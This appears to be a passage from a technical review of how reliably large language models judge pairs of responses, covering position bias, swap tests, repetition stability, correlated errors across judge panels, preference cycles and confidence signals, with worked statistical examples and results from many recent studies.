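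The average, p̄, is 0.5 both for a judge that chooses A half the time in each order and for one that always chooses the first position, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Badshah and colleagues accept this limitation because BPE is meant to penalise position bias, not measure it. The average also shrinks towards 0.5 as the bias grows. With d = 0.5, the average is 0.62 without bias, 0.60 when b is 1 and 0.52 when b is 3.

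Averaging the log-odds avoids the shrinkage if the simple model holds. For eight and four votes out of ten, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.49, estimates d, and half their difference, 0.90, estimates b. If all the calls in one order agree, the log-odds are infinite, but adding half a vote to each response in each order keeps them finite. The plain average is more cautious because it gives low confidence for a strongly biased pair. Averaging the log-odds gives higher confidence, which is justified only if the bias cancels.

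Keeping separate counts for the two orders also makes it possible to distinguish position bias from random variation. Two calls in different orders disagree more often than two calls in the same order, and the difference is (p₁ − p₂)² when the same-order rate is averaged over both orders. If p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.38, calls in different orders disagree 57.7% of the time and calls in the same order 38.3% of the time. The difference of 19.4 points is due to position bias, and the rest is due to random variation.

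Most pairs need few calls. The stopping rule of Vardasbi and colleagues makes one call in each order, stops if either response has a majority, and otherwise adds another call in each order, up to 24 calls. It matched the accuracy of always making 24 calls but averaged 3.1 to 4.8 calls for search results and 3.3 to 9.4 for chatbot preferences. Using the judges' stated confidence to stop earlier on pairs unlikely to reach a majority reduced the averages to between 2.4 and 4.7 but slightly lowered accuracy.

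The rule works because, on 94% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, all 12 verdicts agreed in at least one of the two orders. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the judge's preference and its position bias favour the same response in that order, which corresponds to d + b with both terms positive. Their low temperature of 0.1 probably also helped the verdicts agree.

At a higher temperature, stopping early may reduce accuracy more. In the worked example with d = 0.5 and b = 1, neither order is stable. The rule would stop after fewer than five calls on average and choose A 73% of the time. The majority of all 24 calls would be A about 80% of the time, and the calls would be tied about 10% of the time. So the rule suits a developer who needs a label for every pair. For a confidence score, the developer would need a minimum number of calls per order, since two matching verdicts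 leave a wide range of values for p̄.

### Fifteen judges and three measures

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the swap test, with over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges. The judges compared responses from about 40 models on MT-Bench and on DevBench, which covers software development. Shi and colleagues reported three measures.

Repetition stability is 1 minus the average flip rate for an identical prompt, measured with three calls at a temperature of 1. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response in both orders.

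Preference fairness shows which position the judge favours when it is inconsistent. If the judge chooses the second position twice on s pairs and the first position twice on f pairs, the raw score is:

s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f) = s − f

The left-hand side, which Shi and colleagues present as an improvement on earlier measures, simplifies to a plain difference. After rescaling, the score runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first position, to 1, for one that always picks the second. A score of 0.10 means that the share of pairs on which the judge picked the second position both times is 10 percentage points higher than the share on which it picked the first both times.

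A judge can have a preference fairness score near zero and still have considerable position bias, because biases toward the first and second positions offset each other in the score. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a preference fairness of 0.02 and a position consistency of 0.82, which implies that it chose whichever response came second in both orders on about 10% of pairs, and whichever came first on about 8%. The order therefore determined the outcome on 18% of pairs.

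Repetition stability can be put on the same scale as position consistency by converting it to the chance that two repeats disagree. With three calls and two possible verdicts, that chance is 2 × (1 − repetition stability). The table uses this conversion for six of the judges on MT-Bench, where ties were not allowed. The last column gives preference fairness in percentage points, and a positive value means a preference for the second position.

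| Judge | Disagreement between repeats | Disagreement between orders | Preference for second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 20% | −5 |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 24% | −12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 33% | +7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | +18 |

A developer can't rely on repeats in one order to estimate confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated in the same order, but swapping the responses changed GPT-4o's verdict on a quarter of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Flash's on a third.

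Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges isn't the result of random variation. That is clearly true of GPT-4o, but much less clear for o1-mini, a reasoning model. Its verdicts changed almost as often when the same prompt was repeated as when the order was swapped, so position explains only about 4 points of the disagreement between orders. This estimate is rough because the repeats covered a smaller sample of pairs, and because an error of 0.01 in repetition stability changes the disagreement between repeats by 2 points. Still, a judge can clearly fail many swap tests for a reason other than position bias, and two calls per pair aren't enough to identify the reason.

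A judge's bias also varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench (a score of 0.01) but clearly preferred the second on DevBench (0.22). Claude 3 Haiku's position consistency dropped from 0.57 on MT-Bench to 0.23 on DevBench, where it favoured the second position on at least 75% of pairs. The quality gap between the responses strongly affected the bias, but prompt length had little effect.

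### Subjective questions and nearly identical responses

A judge's consistency on one kind of question poorly predicts its consistency on another. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, had 20 models judge one another's advice on 100 personal dilemmas. Each judge compared every model's response with one from the same reference model, in both orders and at a temperature of 0. The judges reasoned before answering and chose from four grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no tie option. Zhao and colleagues counted two verdicts as consistent if they favoured the same response, even if the grades differed.

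On average, the judges were consistent on 49.2% of pairs, about what random guessing would produce. Claude 3 Opus was the most consistent, at 74.6%, and Qwen 1.5 32B the least, at 23.5%. A rate that low implies that the order decided most of Qwen's verdicts.

Several of the same models appear in Shi and colleagues' study. GPT-4 Turbo was consistent on 75% of the MT-Bench pairs but only 38.5% of the dilemmas, while Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 70% and 74.6%, respectively. A developer who relied on the published MT-Bench figures would therefore have chosen the judge that was much less consistent on the dilemmas. The subject isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because the prompts and temperatures also differed.

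Zhao and colleagues treated contradictory verdicts as ties, as the 2023 MT-Bench study did. They also combined the votes of all 20 judges. The majority verdict was consistent on 75.3% of pairs, slightly more than the best single judge, presumably because some of the judges' position biases cancelled out.

Ai and colleagues tested newer judges on harder comparisons. Both responses in a pair contained the same answer and advertisement, and differed only in where the advertisement appeared and in small changes to make it fit. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which was better overall.

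After a swap, the judges failed to give the equivalent verdict in 31.4% of cases on average, and even the most stable judge failed in 24.4%. The mean error was 28.9% when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and 33.9% when it didn't. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues on pairs without ties, because the judges here could declare a tie. A change from a tie to a winner counted as a failure, just as a full reversal did. Reports of swap error on three-way verdicts should give the two kinds of failure separately, because a reversal moves the win to the other response, while a change to or from a tie only removes or adds a win.

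### Contradictory verdicts with high token probabilities

A judge can assign high probability to its choice in both orders even when the two choices contradict each other. Yu and colleagues swapped the order of the two search passages given to four small open-weight models. The models chose a different passage after the swap on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of queries. On about 75% of those pairs, the token probability of the chosen passage was above 0.95 in both orders.

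In the simple model, this requires an extreme bias. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, so d + b must be above 2.94 in one order and d − b must be below −2.94 in the other. Both can hold only if b is greater than 2.94, about six times the preference of 0.5 in the worked example. When both hold, the averaged probability p̄ is between 0.475 and 0.525, and BPE is almost at its maximum.

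A developer who read the token probability in only one order would therefore have missed the problem on most of these pairs, but would have found it by comparing the judge's letter answers from both orders. Swapping adds information even when a developer has access to logprobs.

Yu and colleagues treated each contradiction as a tie because they reasoned that the model could not tell the passages apart. But an undecided judge should give probabilities near 0.5 in each order, and the reported probabilities don't look like that. The models also contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the pairs that combined one of the best passages with one that human assessors had marked as irrelevant. Recording these as ties would give the irrelevant passage half a win, which the judge's behaviour doesn't support. Labelling such pairs "unresolved" would be more accurate, and would keep them separate from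 pairs where the judge declared a tie.

These were small models judging the relevance of passages, so the 75% figure may not apply to large models comparing chatbot responses. The same test can't be run on models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

### Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8

Recent frontier models still fail the test regularly. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare research proposals written by four AI systems on 100 topics in language processing. Each judge saw all 600 pairs in both orders and chose a winner or a tie on five criteria. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after a swap. A change between a tie and a winner counts as a failure.

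| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Significance | 83.2% | 73.3% |
| Feasibility | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Clarity | 91.2% | 74.2% |
| Expected effectiveness | 90.5% | 86.0% |

When one of the four systems drew on a different collection of papers, every figure stayed within about 2 points of these. The differences between criteria are larger. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.6 Sol on novelty but 17 points less consistent on clarity, although both judges read the same proposals. A developer who collects verdicts on several criteria should therefore calculate swap agreement separately for each, because an average over the five would make Opus's clarity labels look more stable than they are.

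These rates are higher than those for the advertisement pairs, but the newer models don't necessarily have less position bias, because the proposals came from different systems and often differed greatly in quality. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, one system won at least 97% of its clarity comparisons against another, and such one-sided pairs are easy to judge consistently.

Ma and colleagues collected only one verdict in each order, so the failures include random variation as well as position bias. Repeating the call in each order for a sample of the pairs would have been enough to estimate how much of each judge's disagreement came from the order.

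## Errors that stay the same under repetition and reordering

A judge can give the same wrong verdict across ten repeats and a swap, because these checks reveal an error only if it changes from one call to the next. A judge that tends to prefer longer responses makes the same mistake every time, since neither resending the prompt nor swapping the two responses changes which one is longer. The same applies to a judge that favours text in its own style, or that accepts a false claim because the response states it confidently.

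### Unanimous verdicts that are wrong

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs with known answers and collects five verdicts from the judge in each order. All ten verdicts agree on 800 pairs, and they are correct on 680 of these, an accuracy of 85%. On the other 120, the judge picks the longer response although the shorter one is correct. Treating unanimous labels as almost certain would therefore overstate their accuracy.

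More calls would make the labels look more reliable, but their accuracy would still be 85%. With 100 identical verdicts instead of ten, the lower limit of the Wilson interval would rise from 72% to 96%.

Suppose also that the majority verdict is right on 120 of the 200 divided pairs. A developer who discards all the divided pairs loses a fifth of the data and removes 80 wrong labels, but another 120 wrong labels remain. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 85%. Unanimity helps somewhat in identifying correct labels, with an AUROC of 0.625 here, but most of the errors are among the unanimous labels, which look the most reliable.

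Selecting for swap agreement can make a stable error more common. In the simple model of the previous section, a preference for length is part of d, the preference for one response, not of b, the preference for the first position. Suppose A is better, and the judge would favour it by 0.5 in log-odds if the lengths were equal, but B's extra length shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards B. Then d is −1, and without position bias the judge picks B in 73% of calls. When verdicts from the two orders agree, they favour B 88% of the time, because requiring agreement cancels the position bias but doubles the log-odds in favour of B.

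A developer who suspects a particular bias can test for it by editing the responses. For example, adding sentences with no new content to the shorter response should not change the verdict. This test needs no human labels, but it only works for biases that someone has thought of.

### Repeatable judges with high error rates

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They set the temperature to 0 and turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. For 17 judges, they also sent each pair three to five times and measured test–retest reliability with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for chance-level agreement.

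On MT-Bench, two judges had both a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Both almost always repeated their verdicts when the order stayed the same, but swapping the order changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts and 12.2% of Gemini's. On JudgeBench, swapping changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 21.9% of Gemini's.

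The published bias values seem too large for their definition. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to one position. If every verdict names a winner, a judge that picks the same response in both orders gives each position one win, so only reversals can move the share away from 50%. The distance can therefore be at most half the reversal rate. For Qwen that limit is 0.095, but the published bias is 0.192. Ties may explain the difference, or the published figure may be twice the one defined. The reversal rates support the same conclusion without this problem.

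Swapping would expose the errors of these two judges, but not the errors that a judge makes in both orders. JudgeBench includes correct answers, so the published figures allow a rough estimate of how common errors in both orders are. If a judge is right on half of the pairs where swapping reverses its verdict, its error rate is half the reversal rate plus the share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders.

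| Judge | Same verdict after a swap | Accuracy on all pairs | Estimated accuracy where the verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 66.4% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.5% | 81.2% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 95.6% | 97% |

By this estimate, more than a quarter of Llama's verdicts that stay the same when the responses are swapped are wrong, compared with about 3% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The probability that such a verdict is correct therefore depends on the judge. Measuring agreement with human preferences would not have revealed Llama's weakness either, since it ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses those preferences as its reference, but 20th on JudgeBench.

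Length bias may no longer be the most important stable error. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge, though they limit this finding to the one prompt they used. These values are oddly small, because with 2,391 pairs even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance. A correlation also can't show whether a judge favours length itself or better answers that happen to be longer. Still, nothing in these results suggests that length explains most of the judges' errors.

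Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared nine human annotators with two judges small enough to run on a local machine, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both judges scored 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen on 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Although Llama was more repeatable, its scores were further from the human ratings, averaging 23 points too high.

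Human disagreement can't explain this, because the annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Length doesn't explain it either, since controlling for it changed the judges' correlations by less than 0.03. However, the results are limited in scope because both judges are old and small, the responses came from a tiny version of GPT-2, and the judges scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them. Tiwari also doesn't report the temperature, which affects how often scores repeat.

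### Flips on pairs of nearly equal quality

A judge can flip between repeated calls because it is poor or because the pairs are close, so it is a mistake to treat every flip as a defect. If readers split 60 to 40 in favour of A, a judge that matched this split by picking A in 60% of calls would give the same answer on two calls only 52% of the time. If 95% of readers preferred A, a judge that matched them would give the same answer about 90% of the time.

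In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) use the Bradley-Terry model to show that reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by exactly the size of the quality gap. At a gap of 0.1, the two verdicts are almost equally likely, so a flip provides little information about the judge. At a gap of 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as likely as its opposite, so a flip is strong evidence of an error.

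The study tested six small judges on 200 texts from each of two school collections. CLEAR contains reading passages that teachers had compared by how easy they are for students to understand, and ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the study built a ranking from its verdicts. For four of the judges, the table gives the share of CLEAR pairs on which the judge chose the same text in both orders, and the correlation between its ranking and the human one.

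| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave consistent verdicts on 66% of close pairs and 96% of distant ones. Its overall consistency was almost the same as nano's, but it ranked the texts much better. Gemma 3 4B reversed most of its verdicts but still ranked the texts about as well as nano, because reversals count as ties and the remaining verdicts were informative enough.

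When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on close pairs, it had chosen the first text 97% of the time on CLEAR and the second text 97% of the time on the essays. Random flips would have favoured each position about equally, so position bias outweighed the judge's small preference between the texts.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, only consistency on distant pairs correlated significantly with ranking accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.897. The correlation was 0.559 for consistency on all pairs and 0.245 for consistency on close pairs. The result for distant pairs also holds within each collection, with correlations of about 0.81 for CLEAR and 0.99 for the essays, based on the published figures.

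With only twelve points, though, a correlation of 0.559 can miss statistical significance even if the relationship is real. The points also aren't independent, because each judge appears twice. On the essays alone, the correlation between overall consistency and ranking accuracy was about 0.83. All six judges were small models, and both collections come from education. Brocai and Becker couldn't make the two GPT models fully deterministic, which may have added flips. The essay grades are also coarse, and more than a quarter of the essay pairs had equal grades.

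An accurate ranking is also easier to produce than a set of accurate individual labels, because errors on close pairs average out when each text takes part in many comparisons. A training dataset, however, may contain only one comparison per response. Two responses that look equally good may also differ in correctness, as on the train question, where a flip between the right time and the wrong one is a real error. Brocai and Becker accept that their argument matters less when answers are verifiable and candidates differ clearly in quality.

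### Judge instability and human disagreement

A judge that picks A in 60% of calls might be inconsistent on an easy pair, or it might be reflecting a real division among readers. Its verdicts alone can't distinguish the two. A developer needs labels from several people on the same pair, and some of them must label it twice so that disagreement between people can be compared with each person's own inconsistency.

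Repeat labels matter because people are inconsistent too. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the variance of human scores into disagreement between annotators and noise within each annotator, and points out that one label per person and item can't separate the two. The same applies to choices between two responses. Let p be one person's chance of choosing A on a given occasion. Then:

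disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's repeated labels = 2 × Var(p)

The difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves separates two cases that have the same quality gap in the Bradley-Terry model. In the first, A and B are close, and every reader chooses A 60% of the time. Two labels then disagree 48% of the time whether they come from one person or two, so the difference is 0. In the second, readers want different things, with 60% firmly preferring A and the rest firmly preferring B. Two people still disagree 48% of the time, but nobody changes their mind, so the difference is 0.48.

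These labels, together with repeated verdicts in both orders, make the causes easier to tell apart. If 95% of people prefer A and the judge is evenly split, the instability comes from the judge. If people are also evenly split, the judge's flips may be a reasonable response to the pair. If people are split but the judge always picks A, its consistency hides their disagreement. On pairs with a verifiable answer, the developer also needs that answer, because people can agree on the wrong response.

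Some evidence suggests that models and people find the same items difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with human coders, and with one another, mainly on texts that the coders also disagree about. Unstable judgements from a model may therefore be a useful hint that people will disagree. But the tasks involved labelling single texts instead of choosing between responses, and a text can confuse models and people for different reasons.

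A good judge can appear inaccurate when each pair has only one human label. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three inexpensive judges with single votes from users on 2,351 comparisons. All three disagreed with the user on 15.8% of them, but if their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been only 3.5%. The judges might share a bias, but all three would also tend to disagree with a user who had an unusual preference, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. When the votes were combined to compare whole systems, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs of systems, which suggests that noise in the individual votes contributes substantially to the disagreement.

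A judge's rate of agreement with humans depends partly on which people supplied the labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the verdicts of three judges with labels from experts and crowd workers, keeping only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. All three judges agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority.

People and models can also agree on how two responses differ but weigh the differences differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to choose between responses and, separately, to compare them on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on an average of 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This average covers 19 judges and excludes attribute verdicts that changed when the responses were swapped. Seven human raters showed the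 same pattern on 21 selected cases, with 92.8% agreement on attributes and 57.6% on the winner.

Such disagreements reflect priorities, and repeating the calls won't resolve them. A developer has to decide whether detail or brevity matters more and put that in the prompt. But judges also disagree about facts. When they picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, and when two judges disagree about a fact, at least one is likely to be wrong.

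*BayesJudge* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the ambiguity of each item, each rater's typical errors and the effect of order together, without verified answers. This can distinguish an unreliable rater from a difficult pair when the raters make different mistakes. But if every rater gives the same wrong answer, the labels look just as they would if that answer were right.

### Contradictions across three responses

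With three or more responses to the same prompt, a developer can check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking can match all three. The cycle rate is the number of cycles divided by the number of possible sets of three responses. A judge that chose every winner at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for each set are cycles.

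On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found inconsistency rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. An average can hide a few prompts on which a judge is very inconsistent. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents and found at least one cycle on 33% to 50% of the documents, depending on the judge. On the worst document, 30.4% of the sets of three summaries formed cycles, more than random choices would produce on average. The cycles were concentrated where the summaries differed only slightly.

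Cycles are generally more likely when responses are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's judgements contradicted each other more often as the models it compared became more similar. Judgements from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, contradicted each other more often than GPT-4 Turbo's, and at about the same rate however similar the models were. A cycle among responses of similar quality is therefore weak evidence against a judge, for the same reason that a flip is.

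Ties cause another kind of contradiction, in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most contradictions were of this kind. Combining token probabilities from both orders reduced the rate from 15.2% to 4.4% with Llama 3.1 70B, but a developer who sees only text can't use that method. Many of these contradictions may be harmless, because the difference between A and C may be large enough for the judge to notice even when the differences between A and B and between B and C are not.

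In Brocai and Becker's experiments, the cycle rate rounded to 0.0% for all 12 combinations. Nearly all the contradictions involved ties created by reversed verdicts, and their frequency had a correlation of 0.928 with the reversal rate. The three-response check therefore added little to the swap test there.

Checking for cycles also misses any error that puts the responses in a consistent order. A judge that always picks the longest response never produces a cycle, because A can't be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. Nor does a judge that ranks responses by how closely they match its own style or how confident they sound. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each judge's reliability from comparisons, without human labels. The estimates correlated strongly with how rarely the judge produced cycles, so they partly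 measure coherence, and a coherent judge can still be wrong.

A cycle in a judge's preferences is not always an error if the reference is a human majority. Suppose one reader ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reader is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that predicted every majority correctly would reproduce this cycle and fail a test that counts cycles as errors.

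### Agreement between different models

Asking a second model can reveal errors that the first one repeats every time. If one model favours its own style and the other doesn't, their verdicts will differ on some of the affected pairs. But if both models prefer polished explanations or have learned the same false fact, they will agree on the wrong response.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how often judges make errors together. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

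A calculation for two judges shows how much this reduces the value of agreement. If each has an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of pairs, and less than 1% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, and about 5% of their shared verdicts are wrong. In that case, adding the second judge reduces the error rate from 8% to about 5%, but only by setting aside the pairs on which the two disagree.

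For a larger panel, researchers often summarise the loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This gives an effective number of 1.41 for the three frontier judges. The effective number measures how much statistical information the votes contain and doesn't directly predict the majority's accuracy. Using different companies' models helped little, as the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small judges were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

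*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss with nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and answers were scored against the majority choice of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers from independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On a preference task from RewardBench, the nine judges had 2.0 effective votes.

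Some of the errors in Kohli's experiment are probably close calls, since many of the items divided the annotators. But Kohli's simulation of independent judges accounted for item difficulty, which explained only a small part of the gap. Adding judges or weighting their votes better did not solve the problem, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Models may therefore rarely disagree because the labels are good or because the models share their mistakes. Measuring the correlation between errors requires trusted labels for at least a sample of the pairs, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample before relying on a panel's consensus. Without those labels, the 120 wrong verdicts in the worked example would look the same as the 680 right ones, even if a second judge had confirmed them all.

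## The signals compared on the same pairs

The AUROC figures given so far come from different judges, prompts and datasets, so they can't show which signal best identifies wrong labels. To find out, a study has to compute several signals for the same judge on the same pairs and check them against the same labels. Few studies have done this for preference judgements, and most of the judges they used were small or medium-sized open-weight models.

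### Four judges on three benchmarks

Badshah and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their judges were three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Each judged 2,000 pairs from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, excluding pairs that people had called ties. The judges answered without reasoning, at a temperature of 0. The table summarises the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark.

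| Signal | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | AUROC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.129 | 0.480 | 0.450–0.502 |
| Swap agreement | 0.153 | 0.703 | 0.656–0.768 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.181 | 0.725 | 0.658–0.799 |
| Token probability, average of both orders | 0.129 | 0.750 | 0.685–0.822 |

Stated confidence did not help identify wrong verdicts, with an AUROC below 0.5 in 11 of the 12 combinations. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.015, so most of these values could be due to chance, but the two lowest, 0.450 and 0.457, probably aren't. On MT-Bench, the two larger Qwen models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong.

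Stated confidence had a lower ECE than swap agreement in nine of the 12 combinations, but a score with a lower ECE can still be worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 pairs and always states 85% confidence. Its stated confidence has an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that its verdict stays the same on 80 pairs when the responses are swapped, and that 66 of those verdicts are right. On the other 20 pairs the verdict changes, and nine of the final labels are right. If agreement counts as 100% confidence and contradiction as 50%, swap agreement has an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.66. Swap agreement is the more useful score here, and its calibration can be corrected with labelled pairs. Replacing 100% with 82.5% and 50% with 45% reduces its ECE on these 100 pairs to 0.

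Qwen2.5 32B stated too little confidence in many of its verdicts. It was right on 88.1% of the RewardBench pairs, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.119, but its actual ECE was 0.213.

### What a developer loses without token probabilities

Averaging token probabilities over both orders gave an AUROC that was 0.047 higher than swap agreement's on average, and 0.105 higher at most. Swap agreement's improvement over the chance level of 0.5 was about four fifths as large as that of the averaged probabilities. In every combination, a token probability from a single call ranked verdicts at least as well as two calls without token probabilities. Among pairs that pass the swap test, token probabilities can still separate strong preferences from weak ones. Order-balanced sampling might recover some of this difference from text.

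The loss is small for some judges. For Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to choose between responses, the averaged probabilities beat swap agreement by only 0.004 to 0.015. The two smaller Qwen models were right about 60% of the time on JudgeBench, and neither signal was much use there. Swap agreement had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.59, and the averaged probabilities 0.58 to 0.60.

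Badshah and colleagues also tested Simulated Annotators with the two smaller Qwen judges. Their version counts the votes from five prompts with different example judgements, so it works without token probabilities. Its AUROC ranged from 0.594 to 0.689. Swap agreement did better in five of the six combinations and needed two calls instead of five. For these judges, changing the order of the responses apparently revealed more errors than changing the examples.

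Repeated sampling did worst. With five verdicts at a temperature of 0.7, the AUROC was at or below 0.5 in five of six combinations and 0.501 in the other. This result is questionable because the majority vote also raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on MT-Bench from 73.8% with averaged probabilities to 84.3%. When a judge replies with a single letter, sampling mostly reproduces the letter it already favours, so a vote shouldn't add ten points. The sampled runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps by allowing reasoning, so they are weak evidence against repeated sampling.

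### A trained confidence estimator

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence was somewhat better than guessing for two small judges, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, on four datasets. One of these, HH-RLHF, contains human choices of the more helpful or less harmful response. The table gives the AUROC of three signals.

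| Dataset | Mistral: stated | Mistral: token probability | Mistral: trained estimator | Llama 3: stated | Llama 3: token probability | Llama 3: trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.671 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.523 | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.534 | 0.529 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.713 | 0.647 | 0.662 | 0.720 |
| TL;DR | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.641 | 0.581 | 0.589 | 0.654 |

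In this study, stated confidence was nearly as good as the token probability, though both were poor outside Chatbot Arena. The trained estimator's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.16 higher than that of stated confidence. With three larger judges, for which the study reports no stated-confidence results, the estimator's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.79.

The estimator is a small neural network that combines the judge's token probabilities under many prompts into one score. The prompts come from five simulated annotators with five example judgements each. Any non-empty subset of an annotator's examples can go into a prompt, which gives 31 prompts per annotator and 155 in total.

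During training, the network sees one right verdict and one wrong verdict at a time. It makes an error whenever the right verdict's score C is not far enough ahead:

C(right) < C(wrong) + γ

The margin γ is the required lead. With a margin of 0.05, scores of 0.70 and 0.66 count as an error because the lead is only 0.04. A larger margin should make the ranking more reliable on new pairs, but it is harder to achieve, so training adjusts it to the data. For Mistral, the margin grew from 0.011 to 0.063 on Chatbot Arena but only from 0.010 to 0.025 on HH-RLHF. Removing the margin lowered the AUROC for the two small judges by 0.01 to 0.07.

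This way of getting a confidence score requires about 3,000 training examples for each dataset and, if a developer uses every subset, 155 calls for each new pair. It also requires token probabilities. A text-only version could use the letter from each prompt instead, but Jin and colleagues didn't try one.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

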